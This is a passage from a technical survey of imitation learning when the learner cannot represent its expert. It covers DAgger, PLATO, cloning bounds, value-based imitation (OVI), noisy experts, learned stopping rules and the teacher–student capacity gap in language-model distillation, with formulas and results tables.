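| Behavioural cloning | Expert | Expert |
| DAgger | Mixture of expert and learner | Expert |
| Coaching | Mixture of expert and learner | Adapted teacher |
| PLATO | Adapted teacher | Expert |

Kahn and colleagues also ran a later test of coaching, with PLATO's adapted teacher as the coach. Simulated drones flew through a winding canyon at 6 metres per second and a dense forest at 2 metres per second, using either laser scans or a small camera image. The learner was a network with two hidden layers of 40 units. The researchers trained ten policies per method in each setting and flew each policy through the course 20 times after every round.

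PLATO learned faster than coaching and DAgger, and its final policies flew at least as long before crashing. During training it crashed less than once per round on average, while DAgger and coaching crashed often once the learner had most of the control. In discussing the results, Kahn and colleagues report no advantage of coaching over DAgger. PLATO used the expert's original labels, so easier labels cannot explain its success.

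Kahn and colleagues criticise DAgger for assuming that the learner can copy the expert with small error, which they call unrealistic in some cases. Their own guarantee makes much the same assumption:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + u√κ × O(T) + O(1)

Here κ is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the learner and the expert's labels after training. If a network is too small to fit those labels, κ stays large. The square root makes this worse, since a κ of 0.04 becomes 0.2.

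One comparison by Kahn and colleagues helps distinguish the effect of a small class from that of missing information. They trained another policy on the drone's exact state and a local map of the obstacles, which together are sufficient for choosing good actions. It did substantially worse than the policy that used raw sensor readings. They conclude that the mapping from state and map to action was much harder to learn. Giving the learner better information can therefore make an expert harder to copy.

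PLATO would not help the skier, because its labels would still favour the fast route. Adapting the labels as well might not be enough. Suppose the learner currently follows the fast-route policy, and the teacher minimises the total cost plus a penalty p for each disagreement with it. The fast route costs p with the turn and 9 with a fall, and the easy route costs 1 + p. The teacher makes the turn if p is below 9 and falls if p is above 9. It never takes the easy route, which also counts as a disagreement and so always costs 1 more than making the turn. Retraining could remove the disagreement over the route but not the one at the turn, yet both incur the same penalty because it is based on the learner's present behaviour.

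*Student-Informed Teacher Training* may avoid this trap by training the teacher and the learner together from the start, before the learner has a settled preference. In the paper's maze, a shortcut runs between lava cells that the learner cannot tell apart from the path. An ordinary teacher takes the shortcut. A teacher penalized for disagreeing with the learner learned to walk around the maze, and the learner reached the target in every test run.

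The gains on harder tasks were more mixed. In a drone task, DAgger's learner succeeded 8% of the time and the full method's learner 46%. But the same networks reached 38% without pressure on the teacher, so most of the improvement came from something else, probably the output layers that the teacher and learner shared. In *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025), the learner reached the best possible policy on two small test problems when the teacher was restricted to behaviour the learner could imitate, but not when it copied an unrestricted teacher.

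Retraining these teachers addresses missing information, so the results are only indirect evidence about small policy classes. A teacher can also adapt too much. When *RAIL* tested student-informed training on a simulated robot called QuarterCheetah, the teacher's average return fell from 2,187 to 963, but the learner's return was 721, compared with −484 under DAgger. On another task, CollectHealth, the learner succeeded 49% of the time with the adapted teacher, compared with 84% under DAgger with the original teacher.

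## What a limited learner gains from asking the expert

DAgger, coaching and the cost-to-go methods all need an expert that keeps answering questions during training. If the learner can represent the expert, these extra answers may help very little. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behavioural cloning can match the guarantees of interactive methods in this case if it trains on the log loss. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the expert's action.

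### Cloning an expert the learner can represent

The simplest case is a finite class of deterministic policies, one of which is the expert. Minimising the log loss then means choosing any policy that agrees with every demonstration. Suppose some policy departs from the expert at least once in a fraction q of episodes. The chance that n demonstrations all miss this is (1 − q)^n, which is at most e^(−qn). Adding up this chance over the whole class shows that, with 95% confidence, every policy that agrees with all n demonstrations has

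q ≤ ln(20 |Π|) / n

Until its first departure the learner visits the same states as the expert and pays the same costs. After that it can lose at most R, the largest total cost of an episode, so

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + R × ln(20 |Π|) / n

With a million policies and 1,000 demonstrations, q is at most 1.7%. If an episode's loss is 1 for failure and 0 for success, the learner fails at most 1.7 percentage points more often than the expert, whether an episode has 10 steps or 10,000. This is consistent with the older T²ε bound because longer demonstrations contain more labels, so the same number of demonstrations gives a smaller error per step. The bound can still depend on the horizon through R if every step has its own loss, or through |Π| if the learner uses a separate policy for each step.

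With a stochastic expert, the performance gap between the learner and the expert may shrink no faster than 1/√n. Foster and colleagues also showed that no interactive method improves on cloning for every policy class, though some may for particular classes.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested whether language models gain from asking the expert. Their interactive method was on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores them. To get a teacher the student could represent, they improved a copy of the student by reinforcement learning. On number puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, training the student on the teacher's written solutions was enough to match the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster.

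The student remained far behind its teacher when it copied DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that solves over 95% of the school-level problems in one of these sets. This comparison changes solution style as well as realizability, since the larger model writes solutions in a way the student rarely would.

### Compounding errors return

The counting argument works only if at least one policy in the class agrees with every demonstration, and there may be no such policy when the learner cannot represent the expert. In the exclusive-or example, the best linear rule errs a quarter of the time. If the states are independent, it matches the expert throughout a 10-step episode only 5.6% of the time, so a handful of demonstrations rules out the entire class.

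A learner that cannot represent the expert must settle for a policy close to it. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure closeness by the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' distributions over whole episodes, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. They study the ratio of the learned policy's distance from the expert to the smallest distance of any policy the learner can represent.

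For methods that predict one step at a time, such as cloning, this factor grows at least in proportion to the horizon T. If the closest policy the learner can represent is at a distance of 0.001 from the expert and T = 100, the learner may end up at a distance of 0.1. Errors compound again, and in this case more demonstrations do not help.

The plain log loss can do much worse than a factor of T. Suppose the expert takes an unusual action in one episode out of a thousand, and policy A copies the expert perfectly except that it gives this action zero probability. One such demonstration makes A's loss infinite, so training will select a policy B that tosses a coin at every step. Rohatgi and colleagues propose more robust versions of cloning, but they see little hope of an efficient algorithm that does substantially better than a factor of order T in the worst case. They leave open whether a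 learner that can question the expert could overcome this limit.

If computing time is unlimited, demonstrations are enough for getting close to the expert. Zhang and colleagues point out that one of Rohatgi and colleagues' cloning algorithms makes the best possible statistical use of demonstrations for this purpose, even when the learner cannot represent the expert. Any statistical advantage of interaction must therefore lie in something other than closeness to the expert.

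How closely a learner matches the expert is also a poor guide to its performance. Zhang and colleagues compared the language model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its output. Judging by answer length alone, the two models' output distributions on competition mathematics were at least 30% apart, but their accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points.

### Good actions that the expert rarely shows

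Zhang and colleagues' main result concerns tasks with a single step, where errors cannot compound. As a numerical example of their construction, suppose there are 20 equally common questions, each with three possible answers. The expert gives the first answer 99% of the time. This answer is correct, but the student cannot produce it. One of the other two is also correct, and the expert gives it 1% of the time. The remaining answer is wrong, and the expert never gives it. The student can produce both of these last two answers, so some student policy answers every question correctly.

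A student that learns from demonstrations finds out which answer is correct only when the expert gives its rare answer. After 2,000 demonstrations, it still has to guess on about 37% of the questions. A student that can ask how likely the expert is to give a particular answer needs only one query per question, because a reply of 1% means that answer is correct and a reply of 0 means the other answer is correct. If questions arrive at random, the student needs about 72 episodes to see all 20.

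In general, let C be the largest ratio between the probability that the best student policy gives an answer and the probability that the expert gives it. Here C = 100. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any method that learns from N demonstrations there are tasks on which its success rate falls short of the best by an amount of order

min(1, C × ln|Π| / N)

DAgger would not help in this example. There is only one step, so the learner's actions don't affect which questions come up, and asking the expert for its own answer just produces another demonstration. The learner gains from asking the expert about an answer the learner can give.

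The expert's replies must also rank the student's options by how good they are. Zhang and colleagues split the score that the expert gives an answer into three parts:

score = α × reward + h + b

Here h stands for the expert's preferences that are unrelated to the reward, and b depends only on the question. Suppose a student policy's average score is within ε of the best, and no policy with such a score gains more than δ from h relative to the best student policy. Then the first policy's reward is at most (ε + δ)/α below that of the best student policy. With α = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the shortfall is at most 0.05.

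A two-dimensional example shows how the condition can fail. Each action is a point in the plane and earns a reward of 1 if its height is at least zero. The expert scatters its actions around the point (−2, 2). One student can centre its actions anywhere on the vertical axis. Distillation puts the centre at (0, 2), as close to the expert's as possible, and the student earns 0.977 on average. A second student can centre its actions anywhere on the diagonal where height equals horizontal position. The closest point to the expert's centre is (0, 0), where this student earns 0.5 on average, although it would earn nearly 1 far up the diagonal. As in the skiing example, following the expert as closely as possible leads the second student to the wrong policy.

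The choice of teacher matters even among teachers of the same size. Zhang and colleagues distilled each of two 7-billion-parameter models into the same smaller student. The student solved 25.0% of a set of competition problems before distillation, 32.8% after training with one teacher, and 27.1% after training with the other. The estimated shortfall (ε + δ)/α was smaller for the better teacher. But computing the estimate requires the rewards of students already trained with each teacher, so it can't be used to choose a teacher beforehand.

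### Noisy demonstrations

An expert that makes occasional slips is also unrealizable in a mild sense, because the learner may be able to represent the policy the expert is trying to follow, but not the slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an expert that takes a random action with probability η at each step in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. The learner tries to match the expert without these random actions, which they assume is in the learner's policy class.

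In the worst cases, the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the horizon. If the chance of a slip at each step is η = 0.2, about one demonstration in 1,000 has no slip over 31 steps, and about one in a million has none over 62. When one slip ruins the rest of the episode, demonstrations give almost no information about how to act late in an episode without slips.

A learner that acts for itself can reach the late states and ask the expert there, and each reply is right with probability at least 1 − η no matter how late in the task the learner asks. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm, NAIL, keeps a weight for every policy, as Hedge does, and raises the weights of policies under which the noisy replies are likely. The number of rounds it needs grows in proportion to the square of the task's length, T.

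They tested the idea on small networks that add 31 numbers modulo 7, one step at a time. These networks used gradient descent instead of explicit weights, and the learner always took its most likely action during training. The noisy expert replied at random after the first mistake in an answer. With η = 0.2, this version reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and standard on-policy distillation, which samples the learner's actions at random, learned nothing even after more than a million interactions. Without noise, most methods worked and cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theorem would suggest.

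In another test, a language model with 270 million parameters learned school mathematics from one with a billion. All the interactive methods did substantially better than cloning, even without added noise. The theorem does not cover this case, because the student may not be able to represent its teacher. At a noise level where the teacher got every problem wrong, only one version of NAIL made any progress.

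### Learning the expert's values from its actions

In Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation learning), the learner fits the expert's cost-to-go, Q(s, a), so it has to represent that function instead of the expert's actions. Unlike AggreVaTe, OVI never observes costs and queries the expert only for actions.

It can do this because of the sum of single-step changes that leads to DAgger's own guarantee. In terms of Q, the sum is

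J(π) − J(expert) = sum over steps t of E[Q(s, learner's action) − Q(s, expert's action)]

where the states are those the learner visits at step t. The learner does not know Q, but it has a class 𝒬 of candidates that includes it. If the learner's actions look nearly as good as the expert's under every candidate, they must also be nearly as good under the true one.

Like forward training, OVI trains the policy for one step at a time, starting with the first. For step t it does the following:

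1. The policies already trained for the earlier steps run until step t, over and over, and the expert names its action in each state they reach.
2. The learner starts by choosing among all actions with equal probability.
3. The algorithm finds the candidate in 𝒬 that makes the learner's choices look worst compared with the expert's.
4. It makes each action less likely the more it costs under that candidate, multiplying its probability by exp(−η × Q(s, a)) and rescaling. Here η is a learning rate.
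5. After K repetitions of steps 3 and 4, the policy for step t is the average of the K policies along the way.

To come within ε of the expert's cost, OVI needs a number of expert labels of order

T⁵ × Q_max⁴ × ln A × ln|𝒬| / ε⁴

where A is the number of actions and Q_max the largest possible total cost. The size of the policy class does not appear. The price is a heavy dependence on everything else, since halving ε multiplies the labels by 16. A variant reduces the labels to order T³Q_max² ln|𝒬|/ε², but the learner still has to act in about as many episodes as before.

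### When values are simpler than actions

An expert often has several equally good actions and may choose among them by a very complicated rule. Suppose the learner's input includes 20 on-off readings that have no effect on the task. These readings form about a million patterns, and the expert might use any rule on the patterns to choose between two equally good actions. A policy class that contains every such expert has 2^1,048,576 members. The natural logarithm of that number is about 727,000, so the cloning bound above gives no guarantee with fewer demonstrations than that. The cost-to-go is the same for both actions and does not depend on the readings.

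Viano and colleagues prove a general version in which the expert need not be optimal. Any policy class chosen without knowing the expert must be exponentially large to contain that expert, while one two-dimensional value class fits every expert and task in the family. If the expert is optimal, a suitable value class never has to be larger than the policy class. It can assign zero penalty to the actions the expert might take and the maximum penalty to all others.

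However, if the choice of action matters, the values can be as complicated as the actions. In the exclusive-or example, suppose a wrong turn costs 1. The difference between the values of left and right then follows the same exclusive-or pattern, so a linear value function cannot represent it either. OVI therefore helps a limited learner to the extent that the expert's complexity does not affect the cost.

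Viano and colleagues prove that a learner may need a number of rounds proportional to the number of states if it knows the cost of every action but not where actions lead. This holds even in a two-step task with an interactive expert. The cost-to-go supplies the missing information because it includes the consequences of actions.

### Why recordings are not enough for value learning

Suppose a task has two steps. The first step is to go left or right, which leads to the left or right room. Each room has one free action and one that costs 1. The expert knows the free action in both rooms, so its cost-to-go at the start is zero in both directions, and it always goes left. The learner has two candidate value functions, which differ only in which action they treat as free in the right room.

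No demonstration ever enters the right room, so even unlimited demonstrations cannot distinguish the two candidates. At the start, both candidates assign left and right the same value. A learner that derives its policy from them goes right half the time and, once there, picks the wrong action half the time, so it loses 1/4 on average. Asking the expert once in the right room would show which candidate is correct. Viano and colleagues prove that a large family of offline methods that turn value functions into action probabilities must lose at least 1/4 on some task with three states and two steps.

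Cloning handles this example easily by copying "left". It struggles when there are many starting states and the expert's preferred direction in each is arbitrary, because it has to see every starting state. Viano and colleagues' main lower bound applies to every method that uses only recordings. For some two-step tasks with X states, these methods need on the order of X/ε demonstrations to reach an average loss of ε, even though the value class has just two members. With 1,000 states and ε = 0.05, that is around 20,000 demonstrations. Recordings can be enough if the expert's own behaviour covers all the relevant states, but Viano and colleagues do not consider this easy to satisfy in practice.

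In a larger task of this type, OVI closed the gap to the expert's performance much faster than DAgger did, even though OVI's behaviour never became more like the expert's. DAgger did come to behave more like the expert, because it used its labels to learn the expert's arbitrary preferences.

### Experiments with narrow networks

Viano and colleagues compared four methods on standard Gymnasium control tasks, including CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and Acrobot, where a two-link arm swings itself up. The expert and learner networks all had two hidden layers, with 64 units per layer in the expert and 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 in the learners. On CartPole, a policy network of width 2 has 22 parameters, and one of width 64 has about 4,600. Cloning and SPOIL, an offline method that learns values, received ten expert episodes, while DAgger and OVI received ten rounds of labels on their own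 episodes. The researchers repeated every run with 50 random seeds.

At width 64, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but both got worse as the learner shrank. OVI was the best method at every width and still performed well at width 2. SPOIL generally declined faster than OVI, most clearly on CartPole and Acrobot. Neither asking the expert nor learning values was enough by itself to match OVI.

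This is the most direct evidence so far that a small learner can do well without being able to copy its expert, but it comes from simple tasks. Even a linear rule can balance the pole in CartPole, so the expert's network is far larger than the task requires. After ten rounds of labels, some of OVI's lead could also come from faster learning instead of a better final policy.

In its theoretical form, OVI's policy combines many value functions, so it can be more complex than any single network of the same width. The experiments used a simpler version with one policy for all steps. A control like Li and Zhang's, which separated the effect of the data an ensemble collects from the effect of its extra capacity, would help show how much the added complexity matters. Viano and colleagues list whether the method works for language models as an open question.

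### An expert that reveals its values

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* shows through a lower bound that action values from an expert outside the policy class give no statistical advantage. This seems to conflict with the result for OVI, which succeeds with an expert that no small policy class contains, even though it receives only the expert's actions, which reveal less than action values.

The two results make different assumptions about what the learner knows beforehand. OVI starts with a class of value functions that includes the right one. If the class has only two candidates, a single informative reply can determine the values in every state. The thesis assumes only a policy class and makes as few assumptions as possible about the environment. If there are 2^100 possible states, a learner that knows the expert's values in a million of them will almost never see one of those states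 again, and it has no way to extend the values to the rest. Several of the thesis's lower bounds rely on this difficulty.

The learners also have different targets. In the thesis, the target is a policy nearly as good as the best in Π, which may be far worse than the expert. OVI is designed to match the expert, and the policy it builds from value functions need not belong to Π.

The skiing example shows the benefit of this freedom. AggreVaTe gains nothing from the expert's cost-to-go in this example, because both policies in its class miss the turn. OVI would derive a policy that makes the turn, provided its value class can represent the cost of missing it. Switching to values solves the problem when the skier misses the turn because of how a designer parameterised the policies. But if the skier's legs are too weak, no change of representation will help, and the learner still needs the best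 policy it can carry out.

The thesis also finds that representing values can help in ordinary reinforcement learning, where there is no expert. On some tasks, every method that uses only a policy class needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon, while methods that represent values can avoid this by exploiting the task's structure.

### A learner that may stop

When the learner cannot act as the expert would, it could stop before doing harm. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a learner trained in one environment and used in another, such as a car trained only on dry roads and then driven in snow. The learner has the expert's states and actions from the first environment, but only the expert's states from the second. The aim is for it to stop rarely in the first environment and to do about as well as the expert in the second until it stops.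 In one version, the expert then takes over.

If the expert is in the class, the learner picks one policy to follow and a few others, called validators, all of which agree with every labelled demonstration. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently from the policy it is following. A few validators are enough, because if K validators and one further policy all come from the same random draw, each is equally likely to be the first to differ from the followed policy. The further policy therefore differs before all the validators do with probability at most 1/(K + 1).

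If the expert is not in the class, there may be no policy that agrees with all the demonstrations. Goel and colleagues then start from the policy that departs from the expert in the fewest training episodes, and they penalise validators for disagreeing with the demonstrations instead of excluding them. Let Δ be the smallest fraction of episodes in which some policy in the class departs from the expert at any point, taking the worse of the two environments. With unlimited data and the penalty weight set equal to K, their bound on the stopping rate in training becomes

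(K + 1)Δ + 1/K

The same expression bounds the extra cost in the new environment, as a fraction of the largest possible cost. Adding validators reduces the second term but increases the first, because each one can raise a false alarm. With the best choice of K, the bound is about 2√Δ for small Δ. The second column of the table assumes 100 steps and independent errors.

| Episodes with a departure (Δ) | Error rate per step | Bound |
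|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 21% |
| 10% | 1 in 950 | 73% |
| 20% | 1 in 450 | none |

The guarantee weakens gradually, as Goel and colleagues emphasise, but it counts a whole episode as a departure if the learner disagrees with the expert even once, however harmlessly. A learner that disagrees with the expert in 1% of steps departs from it in 63% of 100-step episodes, and the bound already guarantees nothing once Δ reaches about 17%.

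The experiment used a simulated lunar lander that trained without wind and then flew in a crosswind. With three validators and a suitable threshold, the learner almost never handed over control in still air but often did in the wind. The experiment used a simpler way of choosing validators than the theory does. It also tested only a change of environment, so it does not show how the rule behaves when the learner is too small to represent its expert.

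Comparing policies within a limited class may also fail to reveal some of their errors. In the skiing example, both policies miss the turn, so neither can serve as a check on the other there. If the skier follows the fast-route policy with the easy-route policy as validator, the two disagree at the first step and the skier stops there. If the fast-route policy is its own validator, the skier does not stop and therefore falls. No set of validators from this class would make the skier stop just before the turn.

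## Whether a stronger teacher makes a worse language-model student

Developers routinely train a small student model to imitate a large teacher, a method called distillation. In several experiments, students learned less from a very strong teacher than from a moderately strong one, which researchers call the capacity gap. Students can also fall far short of teachers of the same size, even though the name suggests that the student is too small to represent the teacher.

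### Distillation on the student's own text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In the terms of imitation learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Training the student on text that the teacher wrote is therefore behavioural cloning. On-policy distillation is the counterpart of DAgger:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
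2. The teacher reads the answer. At each position, it computes how likely it would have been to write each possible token next, given the student's text up to that point.
3. The training program changes the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student answers new prompts.

Unlike DAgger, this method discards old answers, so the student doesn't have to keep fitting states that only its earlier versions visited. The teacher also supplies a probability for every token instead of naming one action. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have adopted the method.

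Write p_t for the student's probabilities at position t and q_t for the teacher's. The usual objective is to minimise

E[KL(p₁ ‖ q₁) + … + KL(p_T ‖ q_T)]

where KL(p ‖ q) = sum over tokens v of p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

The expectation is over answers that the student writes. This is the reverse KL divergence, which weights each token by the student's probability. The forward KL divergence swaps p and q, so the teacher's probabilities supply the weights. To save computation, most implementations look only at the token the student actually wrote and give it the score

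ln q_t(token) − ln p_t(token)

Training makes the token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does (a positive score), and less likely if the score is negative. The average score is the negative of the reverse KL.

### Two ways to miss the teacher

The direction of the divergence matters most when the student cannot match the teacher. Suppose the next token can begin a clever step, a plain step or a blunder. The student is too small to tell the clever step from the blunder, so it always gives them equal probability. The best it can do under each objective is as follows.

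| Next step | Teacher | Student, forward KL | Student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clever | 70% | 35% | 7.5% |
| Plain | 29.9% | 30% | 85% |
| Blunder | 0.1% | 35% | 7.5% |

Forward KL penalises the student for giving a low probability to something the teacher does often, so the student keeps the clever step at 35%, even though this means blundering just as often. Reverse KL penalises the student for doing things the teacher almost never does. A student at 35% would score 0.7 for each clever step and −5.9 for each blunder, so training moves it towards the plain step.

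If the clever and plain steps both lead to a correct answer, the reverse-KL student succeeds 92.5% of the time and the forward-KL student 65%. If only the clever step does, the success rates are 7.5% and 35%. Neither objective depends on whether the answer is correct.

Reverse KL also makes learning depend on where the student starts. Suppose there are two tokens and the student can represent any probabilities for them. The teacher gives one token 90%, and the student gives it 0.01%. The student writes this token once in 10,000 attempts on average, so the teacher almost never scores it. Scoring every token at every position doesn't solve the problem, because the reverse-KL gradient for a token is proportional to the student's probability for it. With a softmax output layer, the initial gradient towards the teacher's preferred token is nearly 800 times smaller than under forward KL.

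### From image classifiers to a scaling law

Researchers first described the capacity gap in computer vision. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that larger, more accurate models often made poor teachers. They concluded that small students could not mimic large teachers, and that stopping the teacher's training early reduced the problem. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, also found that a wider gap could lower the student's performance, and they proposed placing a medium-sized model between the teacher and the student.

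In *Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Distillation* (2020), a 14-layer student became less accurate once its teacher had more than 32 layers. The disagreement between student and teacher kept growing with the teacher's size. The paper attributes this to the student's limited capacity, but a student that could represent the teacher and only learned slowly would show the same growing disagreement.

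*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) reports a rule that the best teacher is about 2.5 times the size of the student. Unlike most small models, the students in these experiments began as pruned copies of their teachers.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, with students and teachers from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary web text, so errors in student-written text played no part. As the teacher improved, the student's loss first fell and then rose, while the disagreement between student and teacher grew in every case.

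The fitted formula for the student's loss on real text, L_S, is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L_alone))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, and L_alone is the loss the student would reach by training on real text without a teacher. N is the student's number of parameters, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the remaining letters are positive constants. A better teacher lowers the first term, L_T, but raises the rest of the formula, which measures how hard the teacher is to mimic. Beyond some point, the increase is larger than the decrease. The formula fits the experiments to within about 1%.

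Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time harms the student as much as a large one trained briefly to the same loss. The 2.5-times rule would then hold only for teachers whose size and training data grow together in the usual proportion. In their account, the gap covers both what the student can represent and how well it can optimise.

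The limit on what the student can represent cannot be the whole explanation. If a teacher's probabilities match real text exactly, training on them with forward KL has the same average loss as training on real text, apart from a constant. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the student would reach the lowest loss that its size allows, and no weaker teacher could improve on that. So if a perfect teacher does harm, the cause must be limited data or imperfect optimisation. This argument, which isn't in the paper, applies only to the loss on text. A student that imitates a perfect expert as closely as it can may still perform a task poorly, as in the skiing example.

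### Three possible causes

A student may learn little from a strong teacher for any of these reasons:

- **Representation.** No setting of the student's weights comes close to the teacher's behaviour. A larger student would help.
- **Starting point.** A suitable setting exists, but training doesn't reach it from the student's initial weights. A student of the same size with different initial weights would help.
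- **Signal.** The teacher's scores on the student's text do not reliably favour better answers, or they hardly differ from what the student already does. Another teacher of the same size could help.

Comparing a large teacher with a small one does not separate these causes. The student may be unable to represent the larger model, but the larger model may also write in an unfamiliar style or provide little information about the student's mistakes. More useful experiments hold one model's size fixed and change something else.

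### Students trained on written solutions

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested ten students from two model families, Qwen and Llama. The students trained on teachers' solutions to problems from a set of 7,500 and then took five mathematics tests. In one comparison, one teacher had 3 billion parameters and the other had 72 billion. In the second comparison, both teachers had 32 billion parameters, but one wrote short solutions and the other wrote long ones in which it checked and revised its reasoning. The table gives average scores for the Qwen students.

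| Student's parameters | 3B teacher | 72B teacher | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 32 billion | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The effect of the teacher's size is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only three of the ten students did better with the small teacher, and for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the difference was 0.8 points. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the average by about 0.7 points. The style of the solutions had a larger effect, even when the teachers were the same size.

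Li, Yue and colleagues also compared two students of 1.5 billion parameters, one general and one specialised in mathematics. The specialist had a much smaller disadvantage with long solutions and gained more from the large teacher. Small students that had already received instruction training also generally had less trouble than models that had only learned to predict text. Size was the same within each pair, so these differences probably come from what the students had learned beforehand. The researchers suggest that the general student lacks knowledge of mathematics.

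*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiments with the Qwen students and added the students' scores before distillation, which the original comparison lacked. Distillation had made the student worse in most cases. The original experiment had therefore largely measured which teacher did less damage to a student that could already solve such problems.

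They also object that Li, Yue and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers solved, so that the two training sets differed only in how the solutions were written. In practice, a developer would use every correct solution, and a stronger teacher supplies more of them, including solutions to harder problems.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 15 reasoning tasks where the teachers outperformed the students by at least 30 percentage points on average. They used each teacher's full set of correct solutions. For each task, they checked whether the weaker teacher produced better students at the smallest sizes, and whether this advantage shrank or reversed as the students grew.

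| Comparison | Tasks where distillation consistently helped | Of these, tasks with the capacity-gap pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 14B and 72B teachers | 11 | 8 |
| Short and long solutions | 10 | 2 |

They conclude that the capacity gap does not consistently dominate. That fairly describes both rows together, but the first row shows the capacity-gap pattern in most tasks. The individual results are also noisy, since each task had only about 100 test questions and most configurations ran once. When the researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds, no capacity-gap pattern held up across seeds.

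On the tasks where the two teachers differed most in ability, the stronger one produced students that were at least as good. Most of its advantage came from the amount of data. On two tasks, the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions, and its advantage largely disappeared when both training sets contained the same problems. So a strong teacher can be the better choice even if its solutions are no easier to learn from. On-policy distillation removes this advantage in data quantity, because the student writes all the text and any teacher can score all of it.

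### Same size, different results

Li, Zuo and colleagues report a failure of on-policy distillation. Their student, R1-Distill-1.5B, had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. They compared two teachers. One was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same training programme, and the other was JustRL-1.5B, a copy of the student that had gone through further reinforcement learning. The student learned nothing from the 7B teacher, even though that teacher was slightly better at mathematics than JustRL. With JustRL as the teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them.

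This looks like a capacity gap, since the student can certainly represent JustRL but may be unable to represent the larger model. However, the same student improved substantially with a different 7B teacher, which other researchers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the 7B teacher that failed.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide a wider comparison in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*. They trained two students with five teachers each and measured the gain in average accuracy, in percentage points, on six mathematics competitions.

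| Student | Teacher | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.2 |
| | Light-R1-7B | 0.7 |
| | Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.5 |
| | JustRL-1.5B | 8.1 |
| | Nemotron-1.5B | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 0.5 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 2.3 |
| | Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning on mathematics | 5.1 |
| | Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning on code | 8.8 |
| | Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning on mathematics | 15.3 |

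The three 4B teachers have the same architecture, but the gains from them range from 0.5 to 15.3, so size alone explains little. Size may still have an effect. In both halves of the table, the largest gains came from the smaller teachers, and the 8B model with mathematics training helped much less than the corresponding 4B model. But these teachers also differed in the amount and kind of training they received, and ten pairs are too few to separate the effects of training from those of size.

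Li, Zuo and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of new knowledge. In their view, a student gains little from a larger model that learned from the same data by the same recipe, even if that model scores higher. Yang and colleagues tested whether this knowledge consists of solutions. They distilled from each of a student's two teachers, using 7,000 problems that both teachers had solved and another 7,000 that both had failed. With JustRL as the teacher, the student improved by 4.4 points after training on the solved problems and 6.1 after training on the failed ones. With the 7B teacher, it did not improve on either set. The student must therefore learn something more general than the answers.

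Part of the student's gain from JustRL seems to come from learning how widely to spread its probabilities at each position. At some points in an answer, a model puts nearly all its probability on one token, and at others it spreads it over several. Yang and colleagues adjusted the student's own probabilities to be as spread out at each position as JustRL's, while keeping the ranking of the tokens the same. They then used this altered copy of the student as the teacher. An unaltered copy would have given no signal, but with the altered one the student gained 2.2 points in 100 training steps, compared with 4.8 from JustRL.

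### When the student starts too far away

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on starting points. The students were two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a base model trained only to predict text and one that had received further training. The teachers were 1.7B and 4B models, both improved by reinforcement learning. The table averages the paper's results on four competition tests for a version of the method that limits extreme scores.

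| Student | Before | After the 1.7B teacher | After the 4B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.7 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Further-trained model | 8.7 | 33.4 | 34.4 |
| *The teacher itself* | | *33.4* | *54.0* |

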